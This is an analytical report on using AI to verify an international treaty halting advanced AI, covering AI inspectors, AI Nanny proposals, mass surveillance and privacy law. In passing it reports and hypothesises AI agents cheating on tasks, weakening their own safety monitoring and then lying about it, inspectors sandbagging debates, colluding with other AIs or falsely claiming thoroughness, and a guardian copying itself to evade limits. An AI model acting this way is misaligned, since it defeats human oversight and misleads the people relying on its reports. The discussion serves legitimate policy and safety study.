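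Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year. Debate again helped when the judge could not see the text the debaters had read, but the results were mixed when the judge and the debaters had the same information. Judges also did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

Treaty inspection resembles the case in which debate helped most, because the visiting state's model would not have seen the host's records. The visiting state could have two copies of the leader's model argue over whether the host had violated the treaty. But the debaters in these experiments were trying to win. If the leader had given its model a secret loyalty, the copy arguing that there was a violation could lose on purpose.

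To check a claim that the state has done nothing forbidden, the weaker model would need a complete account of what every chip did. It could compare that account with power readings and maintenance records, but the whole check could work only for declared chips.

### How reliably current models follow rules

An inspector with no backdoor could still be careless or break its instructions. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Among the leading models, the rate ranged from less than 1% of runs to more than half. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring around them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

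An AI inspector that can only read files and choose one of three answers has far fewer opportunities to misbehave than an agent with access to a company's computers. But it could still skim a million pages and report that it had read them all. States can test for this by giving it realistic records that contain known violations. If it catches all 300 violations in a set of independent tests, states can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations like those. These tests cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger was absent from them, or show whether the inspector would catch violations that the testers did not think of.

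### Would an AI inspector favour other AIs?

The inspector might also be biased in favour of the AI systems it examines. There is some evidence of a mild bias of this kind, though none from inspections. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tended to rate their own writing higher than human readers did, and that models better at recognising their own writing preferred it more strongly. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues reported that models choosing between descriptions of products, films and academic papers favoured AI-written ones more often than people did.

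A host could exploit this by having a model write the explanations in its records, ideally a model from the same family as the inspector. States could reduce the bias by making the inspector rely on code and measurements instead of explanations. They could also test the inspector with two sets of records of the same violation, one written by people and one by AI, to see whether its verdict changes.

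Deliberate collusion would be more serious. An inspector might conceal a violation because reporting it would lead the states to shut down another AI. A model's preference for well-written product descriptions is very weak evidence that it would do this. The Redwood researchers prepared for the possibility when they had one copy of GPT-4 check another copy's programs. They mixed in programs in which they had planted backdoors, so that they could catch a copy that approved everything. A treaty body could do the same with false records, as long as the inspector could not tell them from real ones. The inspector and the host's AI would also find it harder to recognise each other or agree on a signal if they had different developers and training data.

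## Global AI guardians and the problem of timing

An AI inspector can only report what it finds, and governments then decide what to do. Several writers have instead proposed an AI that would continuously watch the whole world and stop anyone from building a more advanced one. Such a guardian could act without waiting for two governments that distrust each other to agree on a response. But it would need far more ability and authority than an inspector, and an AI with both could itself be the danger that the agreement aims to prevent.

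### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known proposal for a guardian is the "AI Nanny" described by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. Goertzel expected a "Singularity", an upheaval in which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. Nobody knew how to make that go well, so the AI Nanny would keep dangerous technologies under control while people worked it out.

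The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to online and physical surveillance systems around the world. It would also command a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and building control systems, so it could act on what it found without asking anyone.

Its makers would limit it through built-in goals. It would strongly resist changing those goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. It would avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who suggested it was misreading its instructions. It would also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. The ban on rival AI follows from a broader instruction to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do all this.

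The Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number that Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. If the hard problems remained unsolved by then, people could launch the Nanny again. The handover would be difficult because the Nanny would have to suppress every AI that might surpass it except one. It would have to recognise a safe successor, which people did not know how to do when they built it.

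Goertzel's argument has five premises. The first is that nobody can halt technological progress. The second and third are that, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources, and people become less able to monitor what others are developing. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about a Singularity, and the fifth is that a permanent limit on technology would be undesirable. Goertzel admits that the Nanny is an odious idea but says the same of government, and asks critics for a realistic alternative. An agreement to halt AI development is one alternative, but anyone who thinks it could work has to reject the first premise.

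### Weaker police and networks of equals

A guardian might not need to be superhuman. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe four levels of AI Nanny. The first and simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is an AI built by a large international project, which would rely more on stored knowledge and data than on reasoning. The third is "AI police", a network of narrow AIs that watches for dangerous projects, and the fourth and highest is Goertzel's Nanny. Turchin and Denkenberger hope for a system strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control.

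Alexey Turchin describes the narrow version in more detail. Its power would come from the amount of data it could search, and it would have monitoring tools in every research centre capable of building advanced AI. It would do much the same work as today's intelligence agencies, but without the gaps in their coverage. Turchin thought the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower was most likely to build it, using narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other states and then imposing the system on them. He offers this as a prediction of what a calculating state might do, but does not recommend it, because the attempt could start a world war.

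Another approach is to have many AGIs restrain one another. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, favour a "mutually supportive community of AGIs". As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, a network of AGIs would monitor the world and prevent any member from suddenly gaining too much power. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to an immune system, in which trillions of cells keep a single cell from growing without limit. The network would be much more intelligent in total than any rogue member. For this to work, the AGIs would have to benefit from cooperating and have a peaceful way to settle disputes.

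The network's greater combined intelligence does not help if a rogue AI acts first. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that a single AI might release a deadly virus before the others could respond. The network also needs many teams to succeed at about the same time, but they cite work by Nick Bostrom and colleagues, who found that more competing teams raise the overall risk. And the network is no use to states that want to prevent AGI altogether, because it consists of AGIs.

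These systems differ from an inspector mainly in what happens after they find something:

| System | Level of AI | Response to a forbidden project |
|---|---|---|
| AI inspector | Able to read code and records at a site | Sends a short report to the parties |
| AI police | Many narrow systems | Alerts the people who run it, who may use force |
| Network of AGIs | Many systems at or above human level | Its members jointly restrain the offender |
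| AI Nanny | One system well above human level | Stops the project itself |

### Too weak or too strong

All these proposals have a problem of timing. An AI strong enough to find secret projects may be close to what the agreement forbids, and building it may require the same research. A guardian is possible only if the ability it needs is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

Even if such a gap exists at first, it may close. Better algorithms let secret projects shrink, and better AI helps their operators hide them. The guardian therefore has to keep getting more capable, while the treaty's limit stays the same.

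Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to take AGI seriously only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would make AGI's arrival obvious to everyone. They thought development would then move faster than treaty negotiations. If nobody starts building a guardian until then, it might be ready too late.

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that humans and narrow AIs could enforce rules on AGIs for long, because AGIs would eventually gain great power even if they developed slowly. They concluded that the enforcers would have to include AGIs with reliably good values. But they were discussing a society full of AGIs. Under an agreement that stops AGI from being built, the enforcers only have to catch people, whose machines would be much weaker than AGIs.

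### Is existing AI strong enough?

The simplest reply to the timing problem is that narrow AI is enough. In 2009 this was a guess about future software. By late 2026, AI was already doing some of the work:

| Monitoring task | What AI can already do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres from above | Clymer's classifier found every site over 10 MW in its test | It missed all four smaller sites |
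| Transcribing and translating calls | Israel's Unit 8200 uses small models for this | Access to encrypted calls and those inside a rival's territory |
| Searching permits and other records | Epoch AI's analysts use AI tools for this | Proof that it works against skilled forgery |
| Reading training code | Leading models can read and write complex software | A trial in a real treaty inspection |
| Detecting lies | Models trained for the task do better than people in some experiments | Reliable results on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
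| Finding another model's hidden behaviour | An AI auditor succeeded 58% of the time with its best tool | Reliable detection when a government has hidden the behaviour |

AI does best at tasks that produce leads for people to check and worst when someone is deliberately trying to fool it, which is normal in a search for secret projects. No one has shown that a system could run a worldwide search for years without people correcting it, and people or robots would still have to enter buildings and seize chips. Existing AI can therefore help inspectors and intelligence analysts but not replace them, and it is far from capable of serving as Goertzel's Nanny.

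Much of this AI is also no longer narrow. Unlike a program that only recognises cooling towers, a language model that reads training code can also write it. In 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposed stopping development before AI could automate AI research. It cited experts whose median forecasts for that point ranged from 2028 to 2033. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, models that can judge whether a project's research is forbidden will soon be able to do the research themselves.

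Most monitoring does not need such models. A treaty could set its limit well below the most capable models of 2026 and still allow small transcription models and simple image classifiers. An AI inspector that has to understand advanced AI research is the most likely to need capabilities that the treaty restricts.

### Exempting the monitors and freezing them

States could keep the AI they already have for monitoring and agree not to improve it. MIRI's proposed agreement would allow the use of existing AI, so a model trained before the halt could become an inspector without a special exemption. States could also adapt it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens of inspection records would take:

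6 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

The agreement would require approval and monitoring only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, more than 16 times as much. If only the new computation counted, inspectors could teach the model about a new kind of chip or disguise without breaking the rules. They would need an exemption to train a replacement from scratch with more than 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the ban begins.

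A frozen model would lose its advantage over time. Suppose developers used 10^27 FLOP to train it, and better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The hidden project with 10,000 chips, which performs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, could match the frozen model after about two and a half years. One that used 10^24 FLOP would need just over six years.

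A successful halt would also slow research on algorithms. MIRI guesses that progress would fall to a third of its current rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped. At that rate, the two periods would be about seven and a half years and nineteen years. Even after those periods, the monitors would probably have far more chips than the secret project and could run many more copies of their model. So freezing could work for years, but states should not expect one frozen system to protect them for as long as Goertzel's 200 years.

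An exemption for new monitoring systems would last longer but would be easier to abuse, because every state with a forbidden project would have a reason to call it a monitoring system. A genuine monitoring system could be dangerous too, because the state controlling it might only have to change its instructions to use it for AI research. Nuclear treaties offer little guidance here, since inspectors do not need nuclear weapons to look for them. At a minimum, the states would have to jointly approve each training run, keep the model in data centres that both sides monitor and limit it to agreed questions. An AI inspector could work under these conditions, but a guardian that has to act quickly and anywhere could not.

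### Using a lead to slow everyone down

Shulman and Armstrong suggested that a power with a decisive lead in AI could use its early systems to enforce safety rules, giving it a chance to "go slow" on the next steps. The leader would not need its rivals' consent, and its first systems would not need to be safe at every level of intelligence, as long as they were safe enough to use to hold rivals back.

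The lead would have to be large. Shulman and Armstrong point out that the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States was therefore the only nuclear power for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet programme. Leads in AI seem to be shorter. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

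Shulman and Armstrong answer that an intelligence explosion could make even a few months' lead large enough for the leader to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely. But the leader would then have to advance its AI very quickly before it could slow down, and during that time it would face the risks that Shulman and Armstrong themselves describe. An AI might behave well in tests while weak and cause great harm once powerful. People would also be unable to closely supervise large numbers of AIs working at superhuman speed.

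Rivals would probably act before this happened. Turchin and Denkenberger note that if an American AI shut down a Chinese one, international law would treat it as an act of war. They think even announcing a plan to build such an AI could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. The reply therefore suggests how a state might use an overwhelming lead it already has, but it is a poor reason to race for one.

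### A guardian needs to be safe itself

The AI Nanny is supposed to give its makers time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend. The most damaging objection is that they would have to solve alignment first to build the Nanny. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that a safe Nanny would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that the Nanny's goals would have to be precise enough to make it stop other AIs without harming people, and that it is unclear how much easier these goals would be to specify than those of an AI with no such restrictions.

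Goertzel replies that the hardest part of alignment is keeping an AI's goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and that the Nanny would not redesign itself. This restriction would make alignment easier if it held. But Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI with a built-in reluctance to improve itself could get around it by building a copy without the reluctance.

Goertzel also relies on instructing the Nanny to listen when told that it has misunderstood its goals, though he concedes that it might misunderstand this instruction too. He imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, and his entire response is "Oops." An open, international development process would make it less likely that the builders gave the Nanny a hidden loyalty to themselves, but it would not ensure that anyone noticed an honest mistake.

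The reply has also weakened since 2011. Goertzel expected the first AGIs to have explicit goals that engineers could write down. He accepted that a Nanny might be harder to make from a system whose designers barely understood its inner workings, such as a close copy of a human brain. Today's leading models are more like the second kind. As MIRI explains, automated training sets their hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give a model a particular goal.

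Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a guardian built from many separate neural networks and a vast store of data would be safer. Its complicated structure would make it hard for the guardian to improve itself, and its size would prevent it from escaping over the internet. These features could help, but they would also make it harder for people to check what the system was doing.

The objection is weaker for less powerful systems. People can check an AI inspector's mistaken report of a violation before they act on it, whereas a Nanny that makes the same mistake may already have sent robots to destroy a hospital's computers. People could misuse narrow AI police to impose a lasting tyranny, but because people would make the decisions, the AI itself would not need good judgement about the future of humanity. States that have not solved alignment therefore have a strong reason to let AI search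 and report but not enforce.

### What exactly would the guardian forbid?

Any guardian needs a rule that separates permitted AI from forbidden AI. Goertzel and Pitt thought the difference between narrow AI and AGI was real but could not turn it into a test. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. About a dozen AGI experts tried to devise such tests at a workshop but reached no definite conclusion. They recommended combining results from many different evaluations and using judgement. That may suit researchers, but it would leave two hostile governments with a lot of room to disagree.

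Goertzel and Pitt also thought a ban would fail because it would take useful products away from people. They could not imagine the American government forcing Google to return to 1997 search technology, or stopping a hedge fund programmer from installing a better learning algorithm. MIRI's agreement avoids the first problem by letting people keep the AI they have. It largely avoids the second by not regulating training runs below 10^22 FLOP, unless the work falls under its separate restrictions on research.

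Limits on compute are much easier to apply than a definition of AGI, because inspectors can count chips and operations. The agreement would prohibit any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take about 18 days to reach the level of compute that requires approval and about five years to reach the level that is banned. A small company could do a lot of ordinary work without an inspector on site, but could not quickly train a leading model.

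The limit is clear, but it restricts the amount of training rather than the dangerous capabilities that states fear. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and it chose a low limit for that reason. Two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would forbid anyone to train them again from scratch. But if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could match gpt-oss-120B after about 18 months. States would then have to keep lowering the limit or accept more capable models.

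MIRI also proposes restricting research on better algorithms, which brings back much of the problem of definition. The agreement would target research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. A method that helps a small model translate medical records might also help a large model do AI research, and inspectors could not tell whether it was legal by counting chips. The states could publish a list of forbidden methods, but they would have to update it as researchers found new ones, and an AI inspector could apply the list only after people had agreed on what belonged in it.

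## Privacy, rights and the danger of permanent surveillance

A system that reads a billion people's conversations to find a few hundred engineers intrudes on everyone, unlike satellite photographs of cooling towers, which intrude on almost nobody. The system could also outlast the treaty it was built for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that some dangers might justify surveillance on that scale, though he was not thinking mainly of AI treaties.

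### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will eventually become extremely likely unless people first change how the world is governed. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and nothing reliably makes governments cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

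Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use one whatever the punishment. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is over 8,000 bombers. If police stopped 99% of them, about 80 would still succeed. States couldn't ban glass and metal, so they would have to catch people while they were preparing, which would mean watching everyone all the time.

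Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" views the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. AI and people monitor the officers for abuse.

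Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world economic output. For today's population, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. Collecting only speech would be far cheaper. At the lowest prices in the earlier estimate, transcribing, storing and reading everything a person says costs about $4 a year.

Bostrom also argues for starting early, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger could publish a dangerous recipe tomorrow. States might build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Building it carefully in calm times might even prevent a frightened government from rushing through a more oppressive one in a crisis. He compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

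Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build the surveillance system, and he does not judge whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He discusses the serious drawbacks only briefly because he considers them well known. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and make people "guarded and blandly conventional". A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Bostrom calls a system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate.

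### How far the argument applies to AI

The argument is strongest where one person with ordinary materials could cause a catastrophe, but building AGI still takes large numbers of chips. Bostrom puts a race for superintelligence in another category, where the danger comes from a few powerful actors with strong reasons to take risks. There he finds it "less clear how domestic surveillance could help". He thinks it might make treaties easier to verify, but finds it equally plausible that tighter control of citizens would worsen conflict between states, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

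Bostrom's own reasoning therefore gives little support to reading everyone's messages to verify an AI treaty today. It would give more if better algorithms let a handful of people build dangerous AI on a few chips. In the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against Bostrom's remedy, a reader defending him calls mass surveillance necessary only if something like a single malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions.

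Other critics dispute the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we can't safely assume technological development will continue. The first point offers little reassurance if one person is enough to cause a catastrophe. The second matters more here, because a halt to AI development is an attempt to keep one technology from being developed.

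In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He also argues that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation. We can't tell from a novel how large this effect is, but the effect would weaken Bostrom's argument, which treats the number of such people as roughly fixed.

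Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether policies meant to safeguard humanity would instead globalise power. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but calls Bostrom's solution extreme and doubts that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

### What surveillance does to people who know about it

In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the NSA was collecting, and researchers compared people's behaviour before and after. Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, fell by roughly 20–30%, depending on how he measured the change. He found no similar fall for articles on other subjects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with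 the American government fell by a few per cent. Reading about the Taliban is legal, and most of those who stopped were presumably just curious.

In a 2013 survey by PEN America, an organisation that defends free expression, 16% of some 520 American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. PEN surveyed its own members, who probably worried more about surveillance than most people. In a 2016 experiment with 255 participants, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. The reminder made those who thought such monitoring was justified less willing to express opinions they believed were unpopular.

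The evidence for the longest-lasting effects of surveillance comes from East Germany, where about 1% of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders, where the number of informers differed for administrative reasons. After reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted others less, voted less and earned less. The Stasi could imprison people or end their careers, so its effects are probably an upper limit for a treaty system in a democracy, but they may be a fair guide to one in an authoritarian state.

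A treaty cannot avoid this harm by keeping its surveillance secret. People do not change their behaviour because of a programme they have never heard of, but they cannot vote on it either, and the Snowden disclosures show that the secret may come out anyway. A treaty also needs would-be cheats to know that somebody is watching. AI researchers would have the most reason to be careful, especially under an agreement like MIRI's, which restricts some research on algorithms. If it were unclear exactly which research was restricted, a cautious student might avoid legal topics close to it, including work on AI safety.

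### Using the system against dissent

Governments have often diverted surveillance from its stated purpose and used it against political opponents. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from hidden microphones, with an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself. In 2020 FBI staff searched a database of foreign intelligence for information on 133 people arrested during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Another search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A special surveillance court documented these searches, but only after they had happened, and the FBI tightened its rules.

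Surveillance in Xinjiang is designed for repression. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police there used to decide whom to investigate. The behaviour it flagged as suspicious included using too much electricity, having little contact with neighbours and leaving home by the back door. Inspectors searching for secret AI projects would look for some of the same signs, such as an unexplained electrical load or an engineer who has stopped talking to old colleagues. Software that can find hidden chip technicians could be adapted with little change to find people who pray in private.

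AI also makes the change cheap. At the price used earlier, searching a year of stored transcripts from a country of ten million people for critics of the president would cost a government about $7.7 million. The Stasi needed tens of thousands of officers, any of whom might have refused orders, leaked or defected.

### Could surveillance make tyranny permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in his 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat". In the extracts published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he begins by observing that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao.

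Caplan thinks succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. A dictator needs an equally committed successor, but potential successors learn that people in freer countries are richer and happier, and some lose faith. Isolating them from this knowledge would leave the country dangerously far behind its rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps solve the succession problem, and any movement towards world government, which would remove the freer countries.

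Lie detectors could help to verify a treaty, but 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says they could also help a regime identify anyone who is not a true believer. A worldwide agreement supported by shared surveillance and reliable lie detection would combine several things that worry Caplan, even if its founders wanted only safe AI.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). That is equivalent to a constant risk of about one in 20,000 per year. He called the figure a guess and said he had never lost sleep over the danger. 80,000 Hours considers perpetual totalitarianism much less likely than he does. Caplan also doubted that AI was a serious threat, which made it easy for him to conclude that uniting against global dangers could be worse than the dangers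 themselves. Someone who thinks unregulated AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within decades would weigh the two risks very differently.

#### How AI could make institutions last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could let a government or other institution stay in power and pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution could store its founders' values in digital minds, keep copies in many places and use error correction to prevent even small changes. When a new question arose, it could start a fresh copy of an original mind and ask what to do.

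Past regimes depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides, but an institution whose army and police were loyal AI systems would not. If it also dominated the world economically, it could cheaply monitor everyone else as closely as it needed to. Finnveden and colleagues think it would plausibly need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for space. Enforcing a treaty against secret AI projects would already require some of this surveillance.

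A lasting institution need not be bad, since people might want to protect democratic voting or basic rights for a very long time. Unpublished work by Anders Sandberg also suggests that the average dictator would stay in power for only about four more years if nobody aged, so aging may do less to end dictatorships than Caplan supposed.

Most of the argument that AI could make tyranny permanent assumes AGI, so a treaty that prevented AGI would also prevent the best tool for permanent tyranny from being built. But Finnveden and colleagues think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough, and a treaty enforced through AI surveillance would use that kind of AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, points out that encrypted messages and the internet also help people resist. A treaty that required governments to defeat encryption would take that protection away.

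### Does it matter if only a machine reads your messages?

In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner defended the NSA's computerised searches by arguing that "a computer is not a sentient being". A program that scans a letter doesn't gossip about it or think less of the writer, as a person might. Software that discards nearly everything and passes on only a few suspicious messages keeps most private messages from reaching a human reader. An AI that could report only treaty violations would expose even fewer.

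How much better the system protects privacy depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose it sends one person in 10,000 to a human reviewer each day, as in the earlier estimate of staffing. If it chose people at random, a given person would have about a 4% chance of having their conversations read within a year, and about a 67% chance within 30 years. In practice, it would repeatedly flag chip dealers, computing students and foreign engineers, and would never flag most people.

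Opponents reply that collection is itself a harm. The historian Quentin Skinner argues that people lose freedom when somebody gains the power to read their messages at will, even if that person never does, because they then depend on that person's goodwill. The United Nations human rights office similarly concluded in 2014 that the very existence of a mass surveillance programme interferes with privacy. The studies of Wikipedia and Google fit this argument, because few of the people who changed their habits could have had reason to think that an analyst had read their searches.

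The reporting rule is also easy to change. In a machine that searches for treaty violations, it may be one paragraph of instructions to a language model. A government could rewrite that paragraph in minutes and apply the new version to everything it had stored. If people were doing the listening, they would have to learn about the change of purpose, and some may object.

Both sides have a point, but the argument for the machine depends on more conditions. A machine intrudes less if it deletes what it has read, if nobody can change its rule alone, and if outsiders can confirm both. An AI inspector on a sealed computer in a data centre could meet these conditions, because both states would have built it and neither would trust the other to alter it. A domestic wiretapping system is less likely to meet them, because it has one owner, who also controls the archive.

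#### Editing out the private details

Mark Walker's idea of editing people out of surveillance pictures would make collection less harmful if it worked. But Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anonymous data could stay anonymous, and the mathematics supports their doubt. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts can distinguish 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, people, more than the world's population. One fact with many possible answers, such as a date of birth, can replace several yes-or-no facts.

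In 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight film ratings and their approximate dates could identify 99% of Netflix subscribers in an anonymous list, even if two of the ratings were wrong. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to distinguish 95% of them.

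Removing names from conversations may help even less, because language models are good at guessing who is speaking. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 people's Reddit comments. From hints such as a local traffic rule, it inferred details like the writer's home town, age and income with about 85% accuracy. Newer models can probably do better.

Walker's idea also conflicts with the purpose of the search. To find a secret project, analysts need to know that the engineer who stopped publishing is the same one who moved to a remote province. A code could replace the engineer's name until a judge approved revealing it, as Bostrom suggests for his tags. That would protect people from a curious analyst, but not from a government that controlled the judge.

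#### Letting citizens watch the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin took the opposite approach in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anyone can view any camera, including those at police headquarters. Brin thought cameras were coming whatever people wanted, and that citizens should demand the second city. The engineer Steve Mann called watching from below "sousveillance". He and his colleagues wore cameras into shops that filmed their customers, and staff often objected to being filmed in return.

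The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that equal information does not produce equal power. If a police officer demands your identity card, seeing the officer's card does not make you equals, because only the officer can make an arrest. Brin's plan would also work badly for wiretaps, because publishing everyone's calls so that citizens could check the government would leave those calls with no privacy at all.

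Citizens can monitor how a surveillance system is used. A government could publish its instructions to the model, the number of people flagged and the results, and an independent body could keep its own record of searches, which officials could not erase. But a cheating state could use detailed instructions to learn what to avoid. Nielsen considers whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could protect liberty as well as safety. He notes that most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide their work among organisations with different motives, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Open oversight works best for satellite images, which private analysts already study without exposing anyone's conversations.

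### What the law allows

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy or correspondence, so it allows interference that is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Covenant would only weakly constrain the two states that matter most to an AI treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but denies that it applies to American actions abroad, where most treaty surveillance would take place.

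The most detailed ruling comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which decided in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021) that bulk interception does not in itself violate the right to privacy. The court found that Britain's old system did violate it, for three reasons: a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not list the categories of search terms, and officials could search for a named person without further approval inside the agency. It also found too little protection for journalists' sources. In a separate 2023 case, the court allowed people living outside Britain to complain about interception carried out in Britain.

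The court held that interception becomes more intrusive at each stage. It considered collecting messages and immediately discarding them a slight interference, and said safeguards are needed most when an analyst examines the content. This partly supports Posner's view, but the judges were considering software that matched addresses and search terms. A language model that interprets and summarises every conversation does much of the analysts' work at the filtering stage.

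American law protects people in the United States much better than foreigners abroad. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant before the government can listen to an American's calls, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records that Medine's board had criticised. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. A court approves the general rules but not each target, and there were about 290,000 targets in 2024. Congress renewed Section 702 that year for only two years, so it had to consider the law again in 2026. The main dispute was whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans.

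American agencies mostly need no court approval for interception outside the United States. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2022 limits bulk collection to six purposes, including action against terrorism, espionage and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The order does not mention secret AI projects, but a president can add a purpose and keep the addition secret for national security reasons. American law would therefore be a modest obstacle to searching Chinese communications for a secret project, and a much larger one to searching American communications on China's behalf.

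### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026, American courts considered who sets the limits on AI surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare.

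According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

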